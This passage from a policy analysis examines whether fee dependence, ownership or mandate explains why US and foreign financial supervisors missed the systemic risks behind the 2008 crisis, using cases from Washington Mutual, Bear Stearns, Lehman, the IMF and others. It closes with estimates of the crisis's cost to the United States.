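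*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls issuer-pays ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy is strong if each company can choose and replace its evaluator, but weaker if all companies must use a single body, because a company that disliked its result could not switch to another evaluator.

### Changing the supervisor or the payer

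Comparing banks under strict and lenient supervision can mislead, because a risky bank may seek out a lenient supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank. Many state-chartered banks have been on this rotation since the mid-1990s, with a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. The timing is unrelated to the bank's condition, so neither supervisor should systematically find it in worse health.

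Federal supervisors nonetheless downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of these downgrades at their next visit. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. States whose supervisors were lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the government's rescue money after 2008.

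Agarwal and his colleagues changed their explanation for state supervisors' leniency. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012) describes an early version of their study, in which they partly blamed the state departments' reliance on fees from the banks they supervised. By April 2013 they instead attributed the leniency to supervisors' worries about the local economy and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. Supervisors were softer where unemployment was high. The researchers found no sign that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

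It is therefore good evidence that supervisors can apply identical rules very differently. Because state and federal supervisors differ in so many other ways, it is only weak evidence that fees are the reason. The finding about resources is even a reason to charge the industry more, if the alternative is an agency that can't afford good examiners.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that came closer to testing the effect of payment. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the researchers and the state's environmental regulator changed this system for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They assigned each of these plants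 an auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

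The trial shows that auditors can be truthful about a client when the client stops choosing and paying them. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time. The repeat measurements alone might have led some auditors to report honestly. The result is moderately encouraging for SROs, since a member firm doesn't choose its examiner or pay them directly, and a supervising agency can repeat some of the examiner's work.

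### Why a strict supervisor can still miss systemic risk

The Gujarat auditors had to report only what they could observe at each individual plant. Suppose fifty plants on one river each discharge slightly less than the legal limit, but their combined discharge kills the fish. Honest auditors would correctly report that every plant complied. Changing how the auditors were paid would not reveal the problem, because none of them had the job of testing the river.

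OTS had both problems. It was lenient about Washington Mutual's lending standards, which its examiners criticised year after year without forcing a change. It was also blind to what happened to the loans after the bank sold them. Levin said OTS tolerated the risky lending partly because the bank planned to sell the loans. Between 2000 and 2007, Washington Mutual and Long Beach turned at least $77 billion of loans to borrowers with poor credit into securities. One OTS examiner wrote in 2008 that the agency had been satisfied because the loans were "originated for sale", and blamed the SEC and the Federal Reserve for what followed.

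This was a reasonable way for a firm-level supervisor to think. If a bank makes $100 million of loans that will lose $10 million, selling them makes the bank safer. The $10 million loss still happens, but it falls on investors for whom the bank's examiner is not responsible. Even an incorruptible examiner would have approved of the sale if the bank were their only concern.

The FDIC's record supports this distinction. It was stricter than OTS about Washington Mutual's own condition, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that both agencies failed to recognise the systemic risk in letting the bank reduce its own risk by selling bad mortgages to others. The FDIC's strictness protected the insurance fund, which the loans no longer threatened once the bank sold them.

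Credit ratings had a similar limit. According to figures in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written off more than $93 billion by October 2008 on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Unbiased ratings would have shown that each firm's CDOs were riskier than they looked, but not that three such important firms had taken the same risk.

Dependence on fees therefore explains why supervisors were lenient better than it explains why they missed systemic risk. The spillover argument comes closer to explaining why they missed it, because it gives a reason why an industry would not pay anyone to study the whole system. But it can't explain why the FDIC and OTS, which Congress had created and instructed, did not study it either. Their duties and habits centred on individual banks.

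But leniency did make the systemic danger worse. OTS could have insisted that Washington Mutual check its borrowers' incomes without having a theory of systemic risk. In October 2006 the federal banking agencies jointly told banks to tighten their standards for unconventional mortgages, and Washington Mutual calculated that complying would cut its lending by 33 percent. OTS gave its thrifts extra time, and the market for these loans had frozen by the time it made the guidance binding. Ordinary strictness a year earlier would have kept many bad loans out of other firms' portfolios.

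## Did public authorities see the danger any sooner?

Most public authorities saw no more of the danger than the self-regulators did, although several were better placed to see it. The SEC is the closest comparison. From 2004 it supervised the parent companies of the Wall Street brokers that NYSE Regulation inspected, so it could follow risks from the broker into the rest of the group.

### The SEC's programme for investment banks

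When Congress rewrote the banking laws in 1999, it gave no agency authority over the companies that owned the large investment banks. In 2002 the European Union adopted a directive that would restrict these firms' European business unless a regulator at home supervised the whole group. The SEC responded in June 2004 with the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme. A parent company could volunteer its group for SEC supervision, and in return its broker could calculate capital with mathematical models instead of the standard haircuts. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

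Each group had to report its capital under the Basel standards, the international rules for banks, and alert the SEC if its capital ratio fell below 10 percent. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without new unsecured loans (loans without collateral). SEC staff could inspect affiliates that no other agency regulated.

The programme also had something close to a mandate to look for systemic risk, since its written goal was to catch weaknesses that might endanger regulated firms "or the broader financial system". But the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) notes that none of the SEC's criteria for judging the programme's success directly addressed how a firm's failure would affect that system. The SEC's chairman did not seem to regard the goal as binding either. Cox (2008) told senators in *Testimony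 Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets* that considerations of systemic risk "extend far beyond the Commission's mandate".

About 13 SEC staff monitored the five investment banks, in teams of three. The Office of Thrift Supervision spent 31,000 hours at Washington Mutual alone in 2007, the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff. Another seven SEC staff were supposed to inspect the investment banks, but their office had no head. The SEC admitted four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. In March 2007 it began moving inspections from one division to another, and 18 months later the new division had not completed any.

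### Bear Stearns

SEC staff knew much of what was wrong at Bear Stearns. The firm had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in their value would have wiped out that capital. Its mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded its internal limits. The people responsible for checking its mortgage models were too few, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and sat with the traders whose risks they were meant to question.

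The Inspector General hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor, to read the staff's internal memos. Kyle concluded that in the spring of 2006, while looking into problems at one of Bear's subsidiaries, the staff had identified precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis. But they did not press Bear to cut its exposure to subprime loans or to test what would happen if the subprime market collapsed.

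The SEC had an opportunity to limit the brokerage groups' borrowing and did not take it. This is a fairer criticism than some critics' claim that the SEC caused the trouble in 2004 by abolishing a cap on brokers' borrowing. The SEC's staff replied that these brokers had not been subject to that cap before the change, because they used a different capital test that had been in the rules since 1975. Their parent companies had faced no capital requirement.

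The SEC could also watch Bear's cash day by day. The firm had to keep a liquidity pool of at least $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities. The pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008. The SEC's *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (2008) gives the figures for the firm's last week.

| Date in March 2008 | Liquidity pool | Multiple of the $5 billion minimum |
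|---|---|---|
| Friday 7 | $18.0 billion | 3.6 |
| Monday 10 | $18.1 billion | 3.6 |
| Tuesday 11 | $11.5 billion | 2.3 |
| Wednesday 12 | $12.4 billion | 2.5 |
| Thursday 13 | $2.0 billion | 0.4 |

Even Tuesday's fall was less alarming than it looks, because after an adjustment for a rule about customers' money, the pool rose from $15.1 billion on Monday to $15.8 billion on Tuesday. It collapsed on Thursday, losing more than $10 billion in a day. That evening Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined a conference call with the SEC and the Federal Reserve Board, as he recounts in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (2008). The emergency loan followed on Friday. Bear's capital ratio was about 13.5 percent at the end of February and stayed above 10 percent throughout.

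Even daily figures on Bear Stearns's liquidity pool gave the SEC only about a day's notice. A supervisor needed to know beforehand how likely Bear's lenders were to stop lending, and the size of the pool did not show that.

The SEC's test assumed that lenders who held good collateral would keep lending. Under this test, a firm that owes $40 billion in unsecured loans and $60 billion in secured loans, all due within a year, needs $40 billion in its liquidity pool. If it replaces half of its unsecured loans with secured ones, it needs only $20 billion, although it still owes $100 billion to lenders who could stop lending. Bear began making this kind of switch in late 2006. In its own planning, however, it ran a 60-day test that was more realistic than the SEC's because it did not assume secured loans would always be available.

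Cox's defence was that no regulator anywhere had allowed for the loss of secured funding. This seems to be true, and it makes the SEC's mistake more forgivable. But it also made the financial system more vulnerable, because if every supervisor makes the same assumption, all the firms they supervise will be unprepared for the same event.

The SEC's staff disputed much of the Inspector General's report. They complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with them, and compared themselves to engineers who built a ten-foot levee when world standards required eight feet, and then faced a fifteen-foot surge. The Inspector General had not tried to establish why Bear collapsed, so the report cannot show that better supervision would have saved it. But the levee comparison leaves out that the strain on Bear depended partly on how many other firms held similar mortgage securities and borrowed in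 similar ways, and that the SEC supervised four of those firms.

### Lehman Brothers

After Bear's rescue, everyone in government must have known that Lehman might be next. Donald Kohn, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, emailed its chairman in June 2008 that the question was when and how Lehman would go out of business, "not whether" (quoted in Valukas, 2010, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*). Anton Valukas, the lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's failure, interviewed more than 250 people and found that the agencies gathered information but "no agency regulated".

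Lehman had told the SEC that it could not exceed its overall risk limit under any circumstances. In October 2007 SEC staff learned that the firm was more than 20 percent over the limit, which it had recently raised. They asked only whether the right people inside Lehman knew. Lehman ended the breach by raising the limit again. The SEC also knew that Lehman's stress tests left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial property. The tests Lehman shared with the SEC showed losses below $4 billion. When Lehman experimentally added the missing assets in 2008, one scenario produced a loss of $13.4 billion.

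The liquidity figures were no better. On 10 September 2008 Lehman announced a liquidity pool of about $41 billion, and two days later it had $1.4 billion that it could readily turn into cash. Lehman had already pledged about $15 billion of the announced pool to the banks that settled its trades. SEC staff had known since June about one such deposit, $2 billion at Citibank, and thought it did not belong in the pool. They did not make Lehman remove it, and they did not ask whether other banks had demanded similar deposits. As a result, they did not learn until 12 September that Lehman was also counting most of a $5 billion deposit at JPMorgan in the pool.

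Lehman did hide one thing from the SEC, its use of a type of repo called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a firm hands over securities for cash, promises to buy them back and records the deal as a loan. In a Repo 105 deal, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash. According to Valukas, whose explanation Institutional Investor reprints, accounting rules let Lehman record these deals as sales.

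Suppose a firm has $300 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, a ratio of 30 to 1. Just before the end of a quarter, it "sells" $50 billion of securities in this way and uses the cash to repay other debts. Ignoring the extra 5 percent, its published accounts show $250 billion of assets and a ratio of 25 to 1. A few days later, it borrows again to buy the securities back. Lehman removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008.

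Mary Schapiro, who left FINRA to become the SEC's next chairman, explained that the SEC had relied on Lehman's auditors and had not audited the firm's accounts itself. Valukas thought SEC staff should at least have asked about transactions that Lehman kept off its balance sheet. These transactions would also have misled a system-level supervisor, because anyone adding up the banks' quarterly accounts would have underestimated how much they had borrowed.

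Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report*, also mentions an inspection that might have revealed more. In early 2008 the SEC began comparing how all the firms in the programme managed their liquidity. It found that practices varied, but had not finished the comparison when the programme closed.

### Does a voluntary programme count against self-regulation?

Cox ended the CSE programme in September 2008. By then Bear and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, Lehman was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008). He argued that the SEC had less power over the firms because they could leave the programme.

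If Cox was right, we can learn little about FINRA from the programme's failure, because FINRA's members have to belong. But there are reasons to doubt him. A firm that left would have fallen under European supervision, which gave firms a reason to stay. The SEC's own staff, in their reply to the Inspector General, said they had always believed they had broad authority to make a group raise capital or shrink. They did tell the Inspector General that the firms' ability to opt out created tension when the SEC wanted stricter requirements. But Valukas found no instance of the SEC responding quickly to weakness at Lehman, so the SEC never seriously tested its authority there. Cox's explanation also resembles the one FINRA's leaders gave, and he had the same interest in being believed.

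Schapiro called the programme "classic regulatory arbitrage", meaning that firms could choose their regulator. She said its managers' philosophy was not to substitute their own views for the judgement of a firm's executives as long as the firm met its capital requirements and followed its internal procedures. The SEC also let the firms' internal auditors do critical checks that its rules assigned to outside auditors. In practice, each firm set and policed its own risk limits. This was a purer form of self-regulation than anything FINRA does, because an SRO writes common rules and sends its own examiners.

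The case is weak evidence about SROs. It counts against self-regulation by individual firms, and also against public agencies, since government employees funded by Congress chose to supervise this way.

### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve supervised the largest banking groups, lent to banks in emergencies and employed hundreds of economists. It pays its costs mainly from interest on the securities it owns, so it doesn't depend on Congress or bank fees for funding. The New York Fed had also made 14 dealers clear their backlog of credit default swaps, which showed that the Federal Reserve could act on a weakness shared by many firms.

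The Federal Reserve nevertheless misjudged the mortgage boom. In May 2006 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, described the cooling of the housing market as orderly and moderate. In March 2007 he told Congress that the effect of subprime problems on the wider economy and financial markets seemed likely to be contained. Subprime mortgages were a small part of the financial system, and his judgement was reasonable on the assumption that losses would stay with those who had made or bought the loans. But he underestimated how much forced sales and runs could multiply a modest loss.

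Donald Kohn's August 2005 speech, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005), helps to explain the mistake. Kohn set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", after Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman. It held that private interest and technological change, in a stable economy, would generally make people better off. Kohn thought new financial instruments had made the whole system more resilient by letting institutions spread their risks. His argument leaves out an effect in Wagner's model, where institutions that spread their risks in the same way also become more likely to fail together.

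These beliefs affected how the Federal Reserve used its powers. From 1994 it had the authority to ban unfair practices by any mortgage lender, including those that no federal agency supervised, but it did not issue broad rules for subprime loans until July 2008.

### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Britain is a useful case because it had recently abolished its securities SROs. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which already supervised the banks, took over their work in 2001. It was legally a private company funded by a levy on the firms it regulated, but the Treasury appointed its board and Parliament gave it its powers. It could examine banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers, so it had most of the reach that FINRA lacked.

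The FSA still missed the danger. In September 2007 depositors queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended heavily on funding from wholesale markets, and within about a year the government had to rescue much larger banks. *The Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, examined what had gone wrong. Risk.net's *Turner report published* summarises his three causes as imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious defects in the rules on banks' capital and liquidity. He saw an exaggerated faith in markets' ability to correct themselves behind all three.

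Turner acknowledged that his own organisation, the FSA, had concentrated on individual firms, and on whether each had proper systems and procedures rather than whether its business made sense. The Bank of England studied the stability of the whole system but had few tools to act on what it found, while the FSA had the tools but was not looking at the system. Each could assume that protecting the system was partly the other's job.

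He also thought the FSA had focused too much on how firms treated their customers and too little on whether the firms were sound. Adam Phillips, who chaired the official panel representing consumers, objected that the FSA had not got customer protection under control either, according to Langton (2009), in *UK review of global banking regulation calls for changes to supervision*. His complaint recalls FINRA's record with Stanford, and suggests that a regulator that misses systemic risk may not be doing its other work well either.

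The FSA's statutory objectives were confidence in the markets, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. Parliament added financial stability only in 2010. Confidence in the markets arguably already included it, as "the public interest" arguably does for FINRA. These broad phrases allowed the regulators to look for systemic risk but did not lead them to do so.

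### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF is the strongest evidence that a mandate to watch for risk is not enough. Its member governments own and fund it, it supervises no banks, and watching the world economy is one of its main jobs. Yet in its April 2006 report on global financial stability, the IMF agreed that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. In a press release, the IMF (2011) accepted that its warnings should have been earlier, clearer and more effective.

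The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers 2004 to 2007 and attributes much of the fund's failure to see the danger to groupthink. Staff generally believed that a major crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely, and they deferred to the reputation of the authorities in those countries. Economists who studied whole economies worked apart from those who studied financial markets, so few people combined what the two groups knew. Staff also had little reason to raise unpopular views. The evaluators thought political pressure might have played some part, but gave more weight to these internal causes.

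Lack of information is a weak explanation for this failure. Much of what the IMF needed to see was public, including the growth of credit, house prices and large banks' borrowing. It lacked the confidential details of who owed money to whom, which would have mattered for a precise warning, but it could have given a general warning without them.

### The people who gave warnings

A few officials saw part of the danger. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency for futures markets, published a long list of questions about derivatives that firms traded privately. She asked whether dealers should have to hold more capital, disclose more to customers and report their trades. She had no statistical model and based her argument on a series of large losses in the 1990s and on the fact that no regulator could see how much risk firms were taking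 in this market.

Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt immediately and publicly opposed Born. They said that even asking such questions might cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge positions in such derivatives, nearly collapsed. Congress nevertheless barred Born's agency from acting for several months. In December 2000 Congress passed a law that put most of these contracts beyond the agency's authority, even though the same law added "the avoidance of systemic risk" to the purposes of the futures statute.

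Born's warning identified the market and the missing information, but it did not mention housing or give a date. AIG's ruinous contracts were the kind she had asked about, though reporting requirements alone might not have stopped AIG from selling them.

Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the BIS, relied more on data. Borio and his colleague Philip Lowe had studied banking crises since 1960 in more than thirty countries. They compared credit, as a share of national income, and asset prices with their long-run trends. Crises tended to follow when both were well above trend. In August 2003 Borio and White told central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that such booms could build up even while inflation was low, when central banks saw no reason to raise interest rates.

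Their method could identify a dangerous boom in a country but could not predict which firms would fail or when. Many central bankers replied that nobody could reliably recognise a bubble until it burst, and that cutting interest rates afterwards would do less harm than stopping a boom that might be healthy. This was a serious argument, since acting on a false alarm can put people out of work, and the BIS had no authority to make central banks act.

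Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, spoke at the same meeting two years later. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) pointed out that investors judge fund managers and other intermediaries by comparing them with their peers. Suppose a manager sells insurance against a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. In most years the premiums make him look more skilful than his rivals, because nobody sees the risk. His rivals have a reason to copy him, and when they all hold the same hidden risk, a disaster becomes more likely and more damaging.

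Rajan also examined data on banks and found no clear sign that they had become safer, despite the new ways of passing risk to others. He warned that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis, as they did in 2007 and 2008. He proposed changing incentives so that managers gained less from taking excessive risk. He did not name mortgage securities as the likely trigger.

Kohn's speech about the Greenspan doctrine was the Federal Reserve's reply to this paper, and others in the audience were harsher. Rajan had begun his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), by saying that the views were his own. Although he ran the IMF's research department, his views had little influence on its main publications in the following years.

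These warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. We remember Born, Borio, White and Rajan because a crisis came, and we have mostly forgotten the people who predicted crises that didn't. A supervisor in 2005 would have had to pick the right warnings from a much longer list. But even a supervisor who was unsure which warnings were right had enough reason, from Rajan's paper, to ask the large banks what would happen if they all had to sell at once.

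### Ownership, funding and mandate

If self-regulation explained the failure, public bodies should have done better than private ones, or publicly funded bodies better than those funded by fees.

| Body | Owner | Main source of money | Duty to watch the whole system | Saw the danger before 2007? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD and NYSE Regulation | Private | Industry | None | No |
| Financial Services Authority | Private company under a Treasury-appointed board | Industry levy | None explicit | No |
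| Office of Thrift Supervision | Government | Industry fees | None | No |
| SEC's CSE programme | Government | Congress | In its written goal, not in statute | Parts of it, at single firms |
| Federal Reserve | Mostly public | Interest on its assets | Partial | No |
| IMF | Member governments | Members and lending | Yes | Its chief economist did, the institution did not |
| BIS | Central banks | Banking services for central banks | Studied it, with no power to supervise | Its economists did, in general terms |
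| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Government | Congress | None until 2000 | Its chair saw part of it in 1998 |

The bodies that failed differed widely in ownership and funding, so neither can be the main explanation. Fees may have made the Office of Thrift Supervision more lenient, but the Federal Reserve took no fees from the banks it supervised and was just as confident about the financial system.

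Differences in mandate fit the record somewhat better. None of the bodies responsible only for protecting firms and customers recognised the whole danger. Borio, White and Rajan all had jobs that required them to think about entire economies. Born is an exception, because she saw part of the danger without any such duty. The IMF is a more troubling exception, because it had the duty and its staff still reached the wrong conclusion. The table has only eight rows, several of them hard to classify, so it cannot settle the matter.

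The failures of these bodies also can't be counted as independent evidence, because their leaders read much the same research, attended the same meetings and mostly shared the belief that markets would correct themselves. That belief explains the failures better than ownership, funding or mandate does. It accounts for why the Federal Reserve did not use its powers over mortgage lenders, why the SEC deferred to Lehman and why the IMF stayed silent. A duty to monitor the financial system would at least have forced somebody to write the belief down and defend it every year, though they might well have been convinced by their own defence.

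## What did the crisis cost the United States, and how much was due to supervision?

The 2008 crisis probably cost the United States at least several trillion dollars, and possibly more than $20 trillion. The main estimates measure the damage from the crisis or the recession as a whole, and none of them separates out the part that better detection could have prevented. People who want stricter supervision often quote these totals as though they measured the cost of poor supervision.

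### The main estimates

Most estimates count lost output, meaning goods and services that the economy would have produced without the crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed earlier studies in *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) and concluded that the loss could range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. It cited a $5.7 trillion estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress. Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013), in *How Bad Was It?*, estimated $6 trillion to $14 trillion for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. For the San Francisco Fed, Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018), in *The Financial Crisis at 10*, estimated a loss of about $70,000 in lifetime income per American. With roughly 300 million Americans in 2007, that comes to about $21 trillion.

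Other figures measure different things. The U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Crisis Response in Charts* (2012) gives the fall in household wealth. Pew's *The Impact of the September 2008 Economic Collapse* (2010) counts lost income over only 16 months. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, included in its estimate losses that the government's rescue prevented.

| Source | Year | What it counts | Amount |
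|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 2010 | Income lost from September 2008 to the end of 2009 | $648 billion |
| Better Markets, cited by Atkinson and colleagues | 2011 | Lost output, plus output that the rescue saved | $12.8 trillion |
| CBO, cited by GAO | 2012 | Lost output up to 2018 | $5.7 trillion |
| U.S. Treasury | 2012 | Fall in household wealth from peak to trough | $19.2 trillion |
| GAO | 2013 | Lost output, from a review of studies | A few trillion to over $10 trillion |
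| Atkinson and colleagues | 2013 | Lost output from 2008 to 2023 | $6 trillion to $14 trillion |
| Barnichon and colleagues | 2018 | Lifetime income, if the loss is permanent | $70,000 per person |

Better Markets' method is hard to defend because it counts losses that never happened as costs of the crisis. Atkinson and colleagues left out avoided losses for this reason.

### How to calculate lost output

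The simplest measure of the cost is the fall in output, which by GAO's figures was nearly 5 percent between December 2007 and June 2009, from $13.3 trillion a year to $12.7 trillion in 2005 dollars. But this excludes the growth that would otherwise have taken place and any output lost after June 2009.

To measure the cost of a crisis, economists first estimate the path that output would have followed without it. They subtract actual output from that path year by year, using forecasts for future years. They then choose an end date for the count and discount losses more the later they occur, because people value a dollar today more than a dollar in ten years. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, a dollar lost ten years from now counts as about 71 cents.

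Estimates of the crisis's cost depend heavily on the path the economy would have taken without a crisis, which nobody can observe. Pew used a CBO forecast from September 2008, when the economy had already been in recession for nine months. That choice and the early end date help explain why its total is so small.

Atkinson and colleagues tried three paths for output without the crisis. The first assumed that output per person kept growing at its 1984 to 2007 average of 2.1 percent a year. The second continued the growth in output per working-age adult, which gives a lower path because the number of retired people was about to rise quickly. The lowest used the CBO's estimate of what the economy could produce, excluding the recession's effects. They also allowed for the record oil prices of 2008, which might have caused a mild recession even without a financial crisis.

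| Path without a crisis | Loss if oil prices would not have caused a recession | Loss if they would have |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth per person | $13.7 trillion | $11.7 trillion |
| Steady growth per working-age adult | $10.9 trillion | $9.0 trillion |
| CBO estimate | $7.7 trillion | $6.0 trillion |

These assumptions are all reasonable, but the choice among them can more than double the estimated total. Doubling the discount rate to 7 percent has a smaller effect, lowering the range from 40–90 percent of one year's output to 33–74 percent.

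### Temporary and permanent losses

The largest disagreement is about whether the economy ever returns to its pre-crisis path. Suppose an economy with no underlying growth would have produced $15 trillion every year, but a crisis cuts the first year's output to $14 trillion.

| Year | Output without a crisis | Actual output, temporary loss | Actual output, permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.0 trillion | $14.0 trillion | $14.0 trillion |
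| 2 | $15.0 trillion | $14.2 trillion | $14.0 trillion |
| 3 | $15.0 trillion | $14.4 trillion | $14.0 trillion |
| 4 | $15.0 trillion | $14.6 trillion | $14.0 trillion |
| 5 | $15.0 trillion | $14.8 trillion | $14.0 trillion |
| Every later year | $15.0 trillion | $15.0 trillion | $14.0 trillion |

The temporary losses add up to $3 trillion, or about $2.7 trillion after discounting at 5 percent a year. A permanent loss of $1 trillion a year, discounted at the same rate, comes to $1 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $20 trillion. That is more than seven times the temporary loss, although the two economies looked identical in the first year.

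Atkinson and colleagues assumed that output would return to its pre-crisis path by 2023. They called this a middle course, since professional forecasters expected much slower growth. If they had used those forecasts and still counted losses only through 2023, their estimated range of losses would have risen to between $9.9 trillion and $25.2 trillion.

By 2017 output looked unlikely to return fully to its pre-crisis path. Barnichon and colleagues found that it was about 12 percent below the level the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had projected in 2007. To estimate how much of this gap the crisis caused, they used the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, beyond what compensates lenders for the risk of default. This extra interest rises when lenders become unwilling to take risks. Using data for 1973 to 2006, they estimated how output usually responds to such a rise. They then calculated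 that, without the financial shocks of 2007 and 2008, the country would have had a mild recession like that of 1991 and a gap of only about 5 percent by 2017. They attributed the other 7 percentage points to the crisis.

The $70,000 figure assumes that the loss is permanent and discounts it at 5 percent a year. Output per person in 2007 was about $50,000, and 7 percent of that is $3,500 a year, so the present value of the loss is $3,500 ÷ 0.05 = $70,000. At the 3.5 percent rate that Atkinson and colleagues used, it would be $100,000.

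The 7 percent estimate from Barnichon and colleagues is open to question. The CBO blamed much of the gap on trends that had begun before the recession, and some earlier studies had found that financial shocks have only mild, temporary effects. Barnichon and colleagues reply that those studies treated good and bad shocks alike, whereas only bad ones have large effects. Their estimate is still the most useful of the group for judging supervision because they tried to separate the financial crisis from the economy's other troubles, but it can't show why the crisis happened.

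### Why the totals can't be added together

The total in HuffPost's *Financial Crisis Cost Tops $22 Trillion, GAO Says* seems to be the sum of two figures that GAO had reported as separate measures. One was the $13 trillion of output that the country might lose if the damage lasted as long as it had in some past crises. The other was the $9.1 trillion that homeowners had lost in home equity, the value of their homes minus their mortgages.

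Adding lost output to lost wealth counts some losses twice. Suppose a company earns $5 a year for its owners and investors expect this to continue forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the company is worth $100. If a crisis permanently cuts its earnings to $4 a year, it is worth $80. An economist measuring output would record a loss of $1 a year, worth $20 today, and one measuring wealth would record a $20 fall in the company's value. Adding the two would give $40, twice what the owners lost.

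Part of the fall in wealth was not a loss to society. A house whose price drops from $400,000 to $300,000 shelters a family as well as it did, and the next buyer gets it for less. Economists told GAO that prices before the crisis may have been unsustainably high, so the full decline may overstate the damage. The Treasury's figure of $19.2 trillion has this problem because it measures the decline from the peak.

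Atkinson and colleagues also estimated the loss from household spending, since households that cut their spending permanently probably expect a lower income for the rest of their lives. They put the loss at $15 trillion to $30 trillion, depending on the interest rate. But some of the earlier spending was paid for by borrowing against overpriced houses and could not have lasted, so the estimates based on output are safer to use.

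### Why the rescue money is a separate quantity

Some of the largest figures in the debate are for government support. In 2009, the watchdog for the government's main rescue fund estimated that public exposure could reach $23.7 trillion, by adding up the maximum that every programme could spend, lend or guarantee. The IMF estimated direct support to the financial sector at $12.6 trillion, which also included guarantees that were never fully used.

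A government loan may be very risky when it is made, but if the borrower repays it with interest, it costs the government less than the amount lent. By the end of 2012, taxpayers had recovered $389 billion of the $418 billion that the main rescue fund had paid out. The Treasury expected the government's financial rescue programmes as a whole to at least break even.

GAO reports broad agreement among experts that the rescue may have encouraged firms to take more risk by leading them to expect another rescue. Federal debt in 2012 was $4.6 trillion higher than the CBO had forecast before the crisis. But much of that extra debt came from lower tax receipts and higher spending on people who had lost income, so adding it to lost output would again count some of the same damage twice.

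### What the dollar figures leave out

GAO warned that output is an imperfect measure of welfare. It doesn't show who bore the losses, and it leaves out much of the harm unemployment does to people. The economy lost 8.8 million jobs, and unemployment stayed above 8 percent for more than three years. Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs during the 1982 recession were still earning 20 percent less than comparable workers 15 to 20 years later.

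Atkinson and colleagues tried to put a dollar value on the unhappiness caused by unemployment. Unemployment had cost workers about $900 billion in earnings by the end of 2012, and one survey study implied that the effect on well-being was fifteen times as large, which would be about $14 trillion. A German study, however, found almost no net effect, because people without jobs spent more of their time on things they enjoyed. Atkinson and colleagues sensibly left the $14 trillion out of their total.

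The median family's net worth fell by nearly 39 percent between 2007 and 2010, according to a Federal Reserve survey cited by GAO. The campaign group AFREF's *Cost of the 2008-2010 Financial Crisis in Sixteen Charts* (2020) emphasises that people of colour suffered more and that the richest recovered faster. Most of the people harmed had no say in how Wall Street firms were funded or supervised.

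### Was the crisis avoidable?

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which split six to four along party lines in January 2011. The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that failures of regulation and supervision had been devastating. They blamed a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves and financial institutions could police themselves.

The majority attacked self-regulation mostly in the sense of firms supervising themselves, as the investment banks largely did under the SEC's voluntary programme, and did not pass judgement on SROs. Its prime example was the Federal Reserve, which could have set standards for mortgage lending and did not.

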